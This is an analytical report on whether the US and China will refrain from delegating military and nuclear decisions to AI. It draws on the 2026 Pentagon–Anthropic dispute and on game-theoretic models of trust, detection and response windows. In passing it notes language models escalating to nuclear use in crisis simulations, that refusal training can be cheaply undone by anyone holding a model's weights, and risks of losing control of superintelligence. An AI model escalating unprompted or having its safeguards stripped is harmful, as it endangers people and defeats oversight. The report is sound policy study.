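A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, seems to show competition defeating restraint. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

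Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

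OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: directing autonomous weapons, mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract is weaker on weapons than the list. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". US policy permits lethal autonomous weapons, so this clause may exclude few of them.

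OpenAI also says that the contract locks in today's rules even if the government later changes them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that this appears incorrect.

Besides its contract, OpenAI relies on providing its models only through the cloud, running its own safety software, and having cleared staff work with the military. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access would stop a drone that has lost its radio link from using OpenAI's models, but a connected weapon could in principle take instructions from a data centre. Even so, these safeguards give OpenAI some ability to detect a violation. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and it could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon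 used Claude.

Six months later, the Pentagon had still not finished replacing Anthropic. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said in September that the transition was about 90% complete (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that depending on a single model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon now wanted several. With several suppliers, any one company's refusal would matter less.

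The Pentagon also seems to have wanted models that refuse less often. A contract document that the government released under a freedom of information lawsuit called for OpenAI to provide a version with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

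The courts have divided over how the government treated Anthropic. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism, though it said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

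Government policy has moved slightly toward one of Anthropic's limits. A presidential memorandum of 6 June bars officials from using advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Anthropic's concern was broader, because it thought existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with its policy, which could discourage other companies from setting their own limits.

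The dispute partly supports the view that competition punishes restraint. Anthropic lost government work, its rivals gained it, and the Pentagon got the terms it wanted on paper. But competition was not the only cause, since the government tried to cut Anthropic off from government contractors when it could simply have bought from someone else. OpenAI also kept stated limits of its own and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

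### From one country to two

The United States and China are in a different position from two suppliers competing for one customer. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic with another supplier, but no other country can take the United States' place as China's rival. If China delegated decisions to AI while the United States held back, the United States could respond by delegating too, provided it was still able to. Anthropic's limits did not depend on what its competitors did, and the company kept them when OpenAI signed.

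The dispute may still reveal something about what the US government wants. The government's supporters describe the issue as one of authority. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. A government could hold this position without wanting autonomous weapons. It could refuse to let a company decide where humans are needed and still negotiate that question with a rival, as Trump did with Xi in November.

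Chinese officials may draw a different conclusion. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert reports that Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, warned that rewarding the first company willing to cross ethical lines "starts a race to the bottom" and expected the effects to reach rival countries. But China's military was already automating before the dispute. Hiebert cites Georgetown University researchers who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests made since 2022. They found that the military was developing prototypes of AI systems that can identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

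## The view that rivals will hold back out of self-interest

The prediction that competition will defeat restraint depends on a state gaining more by delegating alone than by mutual restraint (T > R). Other writers think this condition fails for the gravest decisions. In their view, a government that let software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would be worse off even if its rival never did the same.

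Peter W. Singer, whose books are on the US military's professional reading lists, makes this case in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He thinks that governments are unlikely ever to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, and that researchers have spent too much effort on the possibility.

### Why a leader might refuse

One reason to refuse to delegate is that the machine might fail. An enemy could try to fool it with false data, and engineers have found it very hard to build AI systems that resist this. There is also no data on fighting nuclear wars to train it on. When researchers at King's College London had language models play out international crises, the models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Singer objects to treating this as a forecast because no leader would give a model that job, but the result also gives leaders a good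 reason not to do so.

A leader who delegates decisions to AI also loses some control over how a war escalates. Scharre warns that combat could become too fast for leaders to limit, and a state that delegates faces this risk even if its rival does not. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that such risks will make decision-makers more cautious about using algorithms in early warning and strikes.

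Singer considers politics the strongest reason to expect restraint, because AI may improve and governments can change or ignore their laws. Political leaders are usually confident in their own judgment, and he doubts that any of them would let an AI pick a Supreme Court nominee, let alone decide whether to start a nuclear war. An elected leader who proposed it would also have to answer to voters. Singer cites a figure that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time".

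Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share authority. Under China's Chairman Responsibility System, only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order the use of nuclear weapons. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Armed forces also have less use for AI in nuclear decisions, because they mostly aim nuclear weapons at large targets chosen in advance, and AI is most useful for finding small, moving ones.

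According to Singer, self-interest explains why Biden and Xi agreed so easily in 2024, since neither would ever have considered letting AI decide on a launch. CNAS's account of a year of grinding diplomacy suggests it wasn't so easy. Both could be right if China accepted the principle of human control over launches but objected to making any commitment about its nuclear forces.

Leaders who want to keep control are much more likely to withhold some decisions from AI than others. Singer reports that China's military wants AI partly so that Beijing can steer operations directly. A ruler who distrusts his generals might prefer software that follows orders exactly to a colonel who might hesitate. He could keep the decision to go to war, delegate thousands of decisions about individual targets to AI, and gain personal authority.

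### The stag hunt and its threshold

Suppose that accidents and lost control reduce a state's payoff by 2 if it delegates alone. T then falls from 4 to 2, while R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 stay the same, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

The cost of delegating has to fall mainly on a state that delegates alone. If it were the same whether or not the rival delegated, holding back would be best whatever the rival did. A higher cost for delegating alone is plausible because the first state to delegate creates the risk that a machine will start a war by mistake, and a second state adds less to that risk by delegating too.

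Let p again be the probability that the rival holds back. The average payoffs are:

- **Holding back:** 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- **Delegating:** 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is at least as good as delegating when 3p ≥ 1 + p, which means p ≥ 1/2. A state therefore only has to think its rival is at least as likely to hold back as not, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma no amount of trust was enough.

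With the other payoffs unchanged, the threshold for any T up to 3 is 1/(4 − T), where 4 − T is the loss from an accident.

| Accident cost to a lone delegator | T | Lowest p at which holding back pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 67% |
| 1.25 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 91% |
| 1 | 3 | 100% |

More reliable military software moves a state down this table by reducing the accident cost, and with it the self-interested reason to hold back. Once the accident cost falls below 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Anthropic's objection to the Pentagon, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, will also weaken as models improve. Leaders' wish to decide for themselves doesn't depend on reliability, so restraint on nuclear launch could outlast restraint on choosing targets.

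The threshold also depends on S, the payoff to a state when only its rival delegates. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. He compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea, so it could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria was surrounded by strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by then, so it favoured intervening early in other countries' affairs.

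If T is 2, the threshold is 50% when S is 0, 33% when S is 0.5, and 67% when S is −1. Two states with identical software could therefore need very different amounts of trust.

### How a small fear can spread

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) analysed a game with the same structure. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling gave each player 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A lone attacker gets 0.5 and the victim gets −0.5. Doubling these payoffs and adding 1 produces the stag hunt above.

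He then supposed that each player has some chance of attacking when he shouldn't, whether through irrationality, an accident or a secret preference for attack. Neither player deliberately attacks if both chances are 20%, but both do if the chances are 80%. The switch comes at 50%, which matches the threshold for T = 2.

Schelling asked whether two players' fears would feed on each other, with each more likely to shoot because the other might be afraid. He found that they don't if both players calculate and both know the chance that each will attack without good reason. Either one of those chances is high enough by itself to justify attacking, or neither player has anything more to fear. Fears spiral only if the players are nervous, so that fright itself makes them more likely to shoot.

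Governments don't know exactly how likely their rivals are to arm. In Baliga and Sjöström's (2004) model, in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, each government knows how inclined it is to arm but can only guess about its rival. Almost every government prefers that neither side arms, but a few would arm whatever their rival did. Suppose, as an invented example, that these are 2% of all possible governments. Governments that would arm if they saw a 2% risk of their rival arming then arm too. If they make up another 3%, the risk rises to 5%, and those that would arm at 5% also do so. If governments differ enough in how they value the outcomes, this continues until arming is certain, even though hardly any of them wanted to arm.

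A stag hunt that looks safe can therefore break down because of a very small fear, and a high threshold makes this easier. In the second-to-last row of the table, a 10% doubt about the rival is enough to cause a breakdown.

Promises are also useful in this model, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström showed that if governments that always arm are rare enough, exchanging unenforceable messages beforehand can reduce the chance of an arms race almost to zero. Every government has a reason to sound peaceful, because it wants its rival to hold back. But the messages are still informative, because moderately tough governments, which mainly want to do whatever the rival does, announce that they are hawks. They would rather know what will happen than keep the rival calm. The peaceful governments and the most aggressive ones both send the peaceful message.

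A peaceful message is useful but proves little about any one government's intentions. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to keep his word. The Shenzhen understanding could still do some good if both governments are in a stag hunt.

Mistakes create a further risk. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, study a stag hunt in which each side may misread a peaceful act as a hostile one. They suggest that such misreadings are more common when military actions are hard to observe, as in covert or cyber operations. When the game repeats, one misreading can start a long spell of conflict between two governments that both want peace. The government that acted peacefully doesn't know that its rival misread the act, so the rival's response looks like unprovoked aggression.

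### Limits that hold without talks

Rivals who trust each other enough to hold back must still settle on the same limit. Schelling tested how people coordinate without talking. He asked 40 people to each claim a share of $100, which they would get only if their claim and their partner's added up to no more than $100. Thirty-six of them claimed exactly half. Other players commanded armies and had to draw a boundary on a map that matched the one drawn by an enemy they couldn't contact. Most followed the river, and the 15 who didn't drew 14 different lines.

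A river can serve as a limit in war when it is the only one and both sides can see it. Schelling concluded that rivals who can't negotiate fully need limits that differ in kind from the alternatives, because a limit of degree leaves each side guessing where the other will stop. The ban on gas in the Second World War was such a limit, whereas allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much and where. In Korea, the American choice to use no atomic weapons was easier to recognise than any cap on their size would have been. Even when such limits are unfair or inconvenient, rivals keep them partly because, if they break one, they may not find another in time to stop the war from widening.

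"A person orders every nuclear launch" meets this test well because it allows no exceptions and matches what governments publicly describe as their practice. Waslekar (2025), in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, notes that none of the five biggest nuclear powers admits to using AI in its launch command systems. He calls this "true but misleading", because they use AI to detect threats and select targets. The American, British and French promise of 2022 covers more of those steps, but only "critical" ones, and what counts as critical is a matter of degree. The easiest nuclear limit to recognise therefore still allows machines to handle most of the process.

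For conventional weapons, "a person approves each use" is a poor candidate for a limit that rivals would both keep. Without exceptions, it would forbid the automatic mode of guns such as the Phalanx. An exception for missile defence, or for targets with nobody on board, raises the same problem as allowing "some gas", because rivals would have to agree on which uses are permitted. One approval can cover anything from a single shot to a whole mission. Approval also takes place inside a command post, where a rival cannot observe it as it could a river crossing.

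Schelling thought one side could set a limit by itself. If a parachutist idly remarks that he would head for the highest hill after an emergency jump, his partner knows where to find him, even if the partner hates climbing. A government could likewise publish a precise list of the decisions it reserves for people. Its rival might treat the list as the standard without ever endorsing it, because no other was available.

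### States that may gamble

Self-interest is least likely to restrain a state that is losing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep machines out of launch decisions. They think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" launch system as a precedent.

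A weaker state may fear that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order a reply, which lowers its payoff S. It may also dislike continuing to fall behind, which lowers R. If R falls from 3 to 2 while T stays at 2, the state will hold back only if it is certain that its rival will. If R falls any further, the state faces a prisoner's dilemma, even though its machines are no more reliable than before.

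New weapons could add to the pressure to delegate. By Singer's estimate, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and weigh a response. Hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre around sensors could cut this to less than ten. Singer expects people to make worse decisions in that time, and he would rather arms control limited these missiles than AI. But a leader who expected to have no time might delegate retaliation in advance and see this as a way to keep control. A state whose submarines would survive the first strike has much less reason to delegate.

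Stronger states could gamble as well. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Singer finds that policymakers increasingly see AI as a contest that leaves the loser with nothing. Policymakers who believe this will put T higher and S lower, whatever the true payoffs are. A government that put T at 2.9 and S at −1 would have to be about 95% sure that its rival would hold back before it did the same.

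## The view that restraint holds only if cheating is caught in time

Leaders may refuse to delegate a nuclear launch out of self-interest alone. For decisions where a country would gain by delegating while its rival held back, some writers think restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the rival would discover a breach soon enough to leave the cheater worse off. The United States and China will face each other for decades, so a government that cheats this year has to deal with its rival's response next year.

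### Playing the same game again

The best-known version of this idea is in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984). Axelrod, a political scientist, invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another for 200 rounds a game. Each program could remember its opponent's earlier moves. The winner was the simplest of the 14 entries, Tit for Tat, by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, where Tit for Tat finished ahead of 61 other entries, some of which tried to improve on it.

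Cooperation of this kind doesn't need trust. In the First World War, soldiers in opposing trenches often avoided hurting each other between battles as long as the other side did the same, against their generals' wishes. A British officer who took over one quiet sector learned that the French there fired two shots for every one that came over, but never fired first. Axelrod concluded that cooperation depends on the relationship lasting, because each side can then expect to suffer later for cheating now.

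Anything that shortens the expected future weakens cooperation. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it, since no reply can follow. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Officials who see AI as a race with a finish line come close to assuming a last round. Because they don't know when it will come, restraint need not collapse completely, but they have less to lose by cheating. A leader near the end of a term also has less to lose.

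Axelrod also warns against trying to ruin a rival. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor after American sanctions because its leaders expected to grow weaker by waiting. Dodge and Hochberg's plan to deny China chips and computing power could have a similar effect if it convinced Chinese leaders that they were about to lose for good.

### How likely detection has to be

Whether a government keeps its promise depends on how much it cares about the future and how likely its rival is to notice a breach. Let δ (delta) be the weight it puts on the next round compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, it values a payoff next round at 90% of the same payoff now. Let q be the chance per round that the rival notices a breach. Suppose that once the rival notices one, it delegates in every later round, so both sides get P in each of those rounds.

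- **The gain from one secret breach** is T − R, which the cheat collects at once.
- **The loss if the rival sees it** is R − P in every later round. Counting each round at δ times the one before, this adds up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

Restraint pays when q times the loss is at least as large as the gain, so the condition is:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

A government that would go on cheating until somebody noticed faces the same condition.

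With R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the loss is 18. If T is 4, cheating gains 1, so a 1 in 18 chance of detection, about 6%, is enough to deter it. If T is 20, cheating gains 17 and the chance must be about 94%. At T = 21 the gain is also 18, so a government that cheats breaks even when its rival is certain to find out. Above 21, even certain detection does not deter cheating. The table shows the lowest q that deters a breach for other values.

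| T | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| 6 | 38% | 17% | 8% |
| 11 | 100% | 44% | 21% |
| 20 | Impossible | 94% | 45% |
| 30 | Impossible | Impossible | 71% |

When cheating brings a modest advantage, weak detection will do. At 6%, an average of 18 rounds would pass before the rival noticed, and a patient government would still not think the breach worthwhile. When cheating brings a large advantage, the rival has to see nearly everything. Beyond a certain point, even a rival that sees everything can't deter a breach, because one round of it is worth more than all the cooperation it would end. (Axelrod's own definition of the prisoner's dilemma excludes a T above 6 here, because two players could then do better by taking turns to exploit each other. Nuclear powers are unlikely to try that.)

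The ceiling on T depends on how long a round lasts, meaning the time from a breach to the earliest possible reply. If the figures above describe year-long rounds and the rival could instead reply within a month, the same patience would give a monthly δ of about 0.991, and the ceiling would rise from 21 to about 230. Axelrod makes the same point about arms control, where he thinks the only stable agreements are "those whose violations can be detected soon enough". A state's response window is the time it has to answer a secret breach before the breach becomes decisive.

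If the punishment for a breach is permanent, a single false alarm can end restraint. If two governments each wrongly saw a breach in 1% of rounds, and then delegated for good, restraint would have an even chance of collapsing within about 35 rounds. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a program would misread each move. The programs cooperated less, but Tit for Tat still won, because it resumes cooperating when its opponent does. He recommends replying quickly but with slightly less force than the provocation. He cites a proposal that NATO move one American division for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised. But a milder punishment deters less, so the rival would have to detect breaches more often.

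### Gan's model of a pause in AI development

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure the response window for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Gan's model doesn't cover delegation, and most of its numbers are illustrative, but it is still the most explicit account of how the time available for a response can run out.

Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both pause research that makes models more capable and continue safety research, but either could secretly break the pause. Both countries' computing power doubles every six months, whether they pause or not.

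At first the follower makes 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, but absorption slows as the gap closes. It would therefore need 12 months, not six, to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Gan treats a breach as decisive once the follower overtakes the leader, so the leader initially has 12 months to respond. That time shrinks during the pause, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same, because the follower's computing power keeps growing and a secret programme that starts later catches up faster.

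Gan's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6 in this report's notation. Gan assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if neither country develops more capable AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Gan also assumes that each country values control over the outcome four times as much as its other reasons for wanting to survive.

A country that cheats undetected gains 0.7 compared with mutual restraint. If its rival catches it in time, it loses 1.5, because the rival restarts its own programme. Cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of detection within the window reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. A shorter window requires more spending on monitoring each month to reach 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

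| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Detections needed per month | Cost of that monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost each country more than the pause was worth. Even before then, the pause is only one of two stable outcomes, since two countries that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat.

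Deterrence also doesn't guarantee that a breach would fail. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that misjudged the odds and cheated would succeed about two times in three.

Gan then varies the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the critical window to 3.45 months and keeps the pause going until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36 months remains for a cheat to catch up. Doubling the cost prevents the pause from starting. If restarting research took two months after a breach was detected, the pause would end in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

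Shared safety research helps too. If the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can confirm that it does, Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe under mutual restraint would fall from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation would become more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the two countries could sustain the pause until month 25.5.

Countries that are closer together in AI development have less time to catch cheating. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. A pause between them could never begin at the original monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost.

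Gan proposes using the model to test plans such as the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China pause development from 2035 to 2040. Under the model's baseline numbers, the agreement would fail long before the five years ended. The predicted timing deserves little confidence, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence.

The assumption that being overtaken is decisive also matters. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the whole 36 months and then restarts still reaches the most advanced stage first, so the follower's breach wouldn't be decisive if only arriving first counted. The more robust result is that growing computing power shortens the window. This held in every variation Gan tried that had a window.

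The threat to restart also has to be believable. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that catches its rival cheating does better to stay paused. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race more survivable. Monitoring becomes too expensive at month 10.4, so the agreement could work for about four months.

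### What changes when the promise is about delegation

In Gan's model, a cheat needs months of secret work before it benefits from the breach. But a government that has promised human approval could break its promise within minutes if the software that finds and strikes targets is already in service. A rival would have no slow catch-up to interrupt, and the response window, as Gan measures it, would be close to zero.

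But the rival can reply just as fast. A government that learns in the morning that enemy drones are choosing their own targets can stop requiring human approval for its own strikes by the afternoon, if it has working software in reserve. The cheater then gains only a few hours' advantage. Whether restraint holds therefore depends mainly on whether the first use does damage that no reply can undo.

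In a long war fought mostly with drones, an army that secretly removes human approval may win more of the daily engagements until its enemy notices and copies it. Because the gain lasts only for those days, the payoff from cheating (T) is only a little above the payoff from mutual restraint (R), and even patchy detection could make cheating unattractive. Repeated play sustains restraint here much as it did in the trenches.

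An opening strike on a fleet could be different. Software might coordinate hundreds of missiles faster than any human staff could, destroying most of the ships that would have fired back. The victim would know about the breach at once but could no longer impose P, so even perfect detection would come too late. Whether delegation often makes such a strike possible depends on how much it favours the attacker.

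The timing of a breach also affects how useful inspections are. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider AI chips with built-in devices that would let rival states verify how owners use the chips. They calculate that inspectors who tested one finished device in a thousand would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. The small chance of catching each device adds up because the cheat has to tamper with so many.

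A navy could keep its promise of restraint for ten years and break it the day a war began, leaving inspectors almost no chance to catch it beforehand. Years of clean inspections would show only that it hadn't yet had a reason to cheat. There is also the separate problem of how much inspectors could see in a command post and what secrets their access would reveal.

How quickly a state can respond to a breach also depends on what the promise covers. If two states promise only not to use autonomous weapons without approval, each can keep the software tested and ready to use in response. If they also promise not to develop the software, an honest state could be months behind a cheat, which is much closer to the situation Gan describes. The narrower promise therefore makes both retaliation and cheating easier, because each state has the software ready.

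A threat to delegate in return may not be credible either. A government might think two automated forces facing each other are so likely to start an accidental war that it would rather be the only side holding back. For it, S is then higher than P, and the threat is empty, like the leader's threat to join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. It would need some other punishment, such as trade restrictions or withdrawal from another agreement.

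Gan's model is a somewhat better fit for AI companies that delegate research to their own models. A company that secretly let a model choose and run experiments would gain little in an afternoon, but the gains could build up over months. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so they resemble the near equals for whom the window is shortest. The comparison is rough because Gan's payoffs describe countries, but it suggests that companies would need quick and cheap checks on one another from the start.

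### Detection as reassurance

Detection may also be useful when nobody wants to cheat. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. The main argument for racing is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they say, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, a state that lost control of the system would be unable to resist it, and the few people who did control it could seize power at home. Rational governments would therefore prefer that nobody built it.

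Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for cheating while the rival holds back, 1 for mutual cheating and 0 for holding back while the rival cheats. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Cheating on a cooperative rival would reduce its payoff from 10 to 2, so a state that expects restraint needs no deterrent. Verification only has to reassure each side that the other is holding back, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that it could do so while being "far from perfect". They expect trust to grow as each state watches the other comply.

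One of their examples requires much more trust. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If China built it, the result would be either a loss of control or Chinese domination, which American leaders consider equally bad. They predict that the United States would build. On those figures, it would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would do the same. The two thresholds differ mainly because domination by a rival counts as a catastrophe in the example but as only slightly worse than a race in the payoffs. People who disagree about whether a trust dilemma is easy to solve may be disagreeing about S, the payoff for holding back while the rival builds.

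Katzke and Futerman are optimistic partly because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which other states could see. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed and suggest separate agreements for systems such as autonomous drones and automated cyber weapons. Their argument applies best to delegation where leaders would prefer that neither side delegated, as with nuclear launch. With drones, a rival may have good reason to cheat and would not need to hide anything as large as a data centre.

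### Promises that a stronger state may outgrow

Repeated play works less well if one side becomes much more powerful than the other. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which the United States develops powerful AI well before anyone else. Rivals might fear for their survival and start a war to stop the United States from getting there first. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince them that it would not use its advantage to destroy them.

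One method, which political scientists call tying hands, is for a government to arrange to be penalized later if it breaks a promise. The usual way is to make the promise in public, so that voters and foreign governments will hold leaders to it. This penalty works like c in the one-round game, so it has to be larger than T − R. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't work here, because an aggressive government would also spend it to be left alone until it was strong enough to attack.

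Patell and Guest doubt that public promises would carry a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments can punish a state only while it still needs something from them. They describe two further problems:

- **The power-shift problem.** A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial once a state has become much stronger. If T is 4 when a government makes a promise, a penalty of 1.5 will hold it. If better AI raises T to 20, the penalty has to exceed 17.
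- **The type-shift problem.** A government's aims can change after it makes a promise, because new leaders take over or because power changes the old ones. Even a sincere promise may therefore fail to reassure a rival.

Both problems apply to promises about delegation. T will rise as military software becomes more reliable, and a different government may be in power by then. The Shenzhen understanding is unwritten, and Trump is due to leave office in January 2029.

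Patell and Guest suggest, among other things, keeping a large stock of American AI chips in another country, so that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They concede that this is unlikely today because it is so far outside normal policy. They also suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force, but existing proposals may not cover autonomous weapons. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A short strike by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition.

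They are more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain. A government unsure whether AI can deliver a decisive advantage, or whether the United States would abuse one, may need only modest reassurance to refrain from war. Regular diplomacy can help by providing new evidence about the other side's aims.

Technical checks need repeating for the same reason. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A government that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to show that its model had passed inspection and that nobody had altered it since.

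## Does delegating decisions to AI favour the attacker?

T, the payoff from delegating alone, is largest when delegation would let a state attack and win before its rival could respond. T is lower when delegation mainly helps a state protect itself, and a state that holds back alone then has less to fear from its rival.

### Four worlds

Jervis asked whether attack or defence has the advantage (the offense-defense balance) and whether states can tell the two apart. He combined the answers to describe four possible worlds.

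| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: states that only want safety arm and act like aggressors | The security dilemma operates, but both sides can be safe at once |
| **Preparations look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed; the build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, because its leaders believed that attack had a big advantage. Jervis thought they misunderstood their own technology. Germany and France could both have been secure behind strong defences, which would have put them in the doubly stable world. He placed most historical periods in the top right corner, because fortifications favour the defender but the armies behind them can also attack.

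Small differences in design can determine whether preparations for attack and defence look alike. In the 1970s, a land-based missile could either destroy a rival's missiles before launch or hit its cities in retaliation, so each new one alarmed the other side. Submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and the submarines carrying them were little use for finding other submarines. Each superpower could therefore build more of these submarines and missiles without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

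Letting a machine decide when to fire the Phalanx gun belongs in the doubly stable world. The gun can shoot down a missile close to the ship but cannot reach an enemy's coast. Two navies with automatic guns are also safer than two without, so P is higher than R, and neither navy has a reason to want a pledge against them. Jervis points out an exception for nuclear powers. If peace depends on each side being able to destroy the other's cities, a shield over those cities is threatening, because the state behind it could strike without fearing retaliation.

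Jervis classed nuclear warning systems as purely defensive because they don't make a first strike easier, and the same applies to software that only interprets radar data. But similar software could search for a rival's submarines or mobile launchers, and the rival might not know how it was being used. Experts disagree about how well such a search would work. Lonergan (2025) contrasts two views in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that a race to superintelligence could create openings for a disarming strike, while Edward Geist thinks AI may make deception easier and so keep nuclear deterrence working.

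With drone swarms and automated cyber operations, preparing to attack looks much the same as preparing to defend. The same small drone can ram a truck or another drone, and searching for software flaws is the first step to both repairing and exploiting them. How dangerous these uses are therefore depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which may change as both sides invest more.

### What happens when both sides build more

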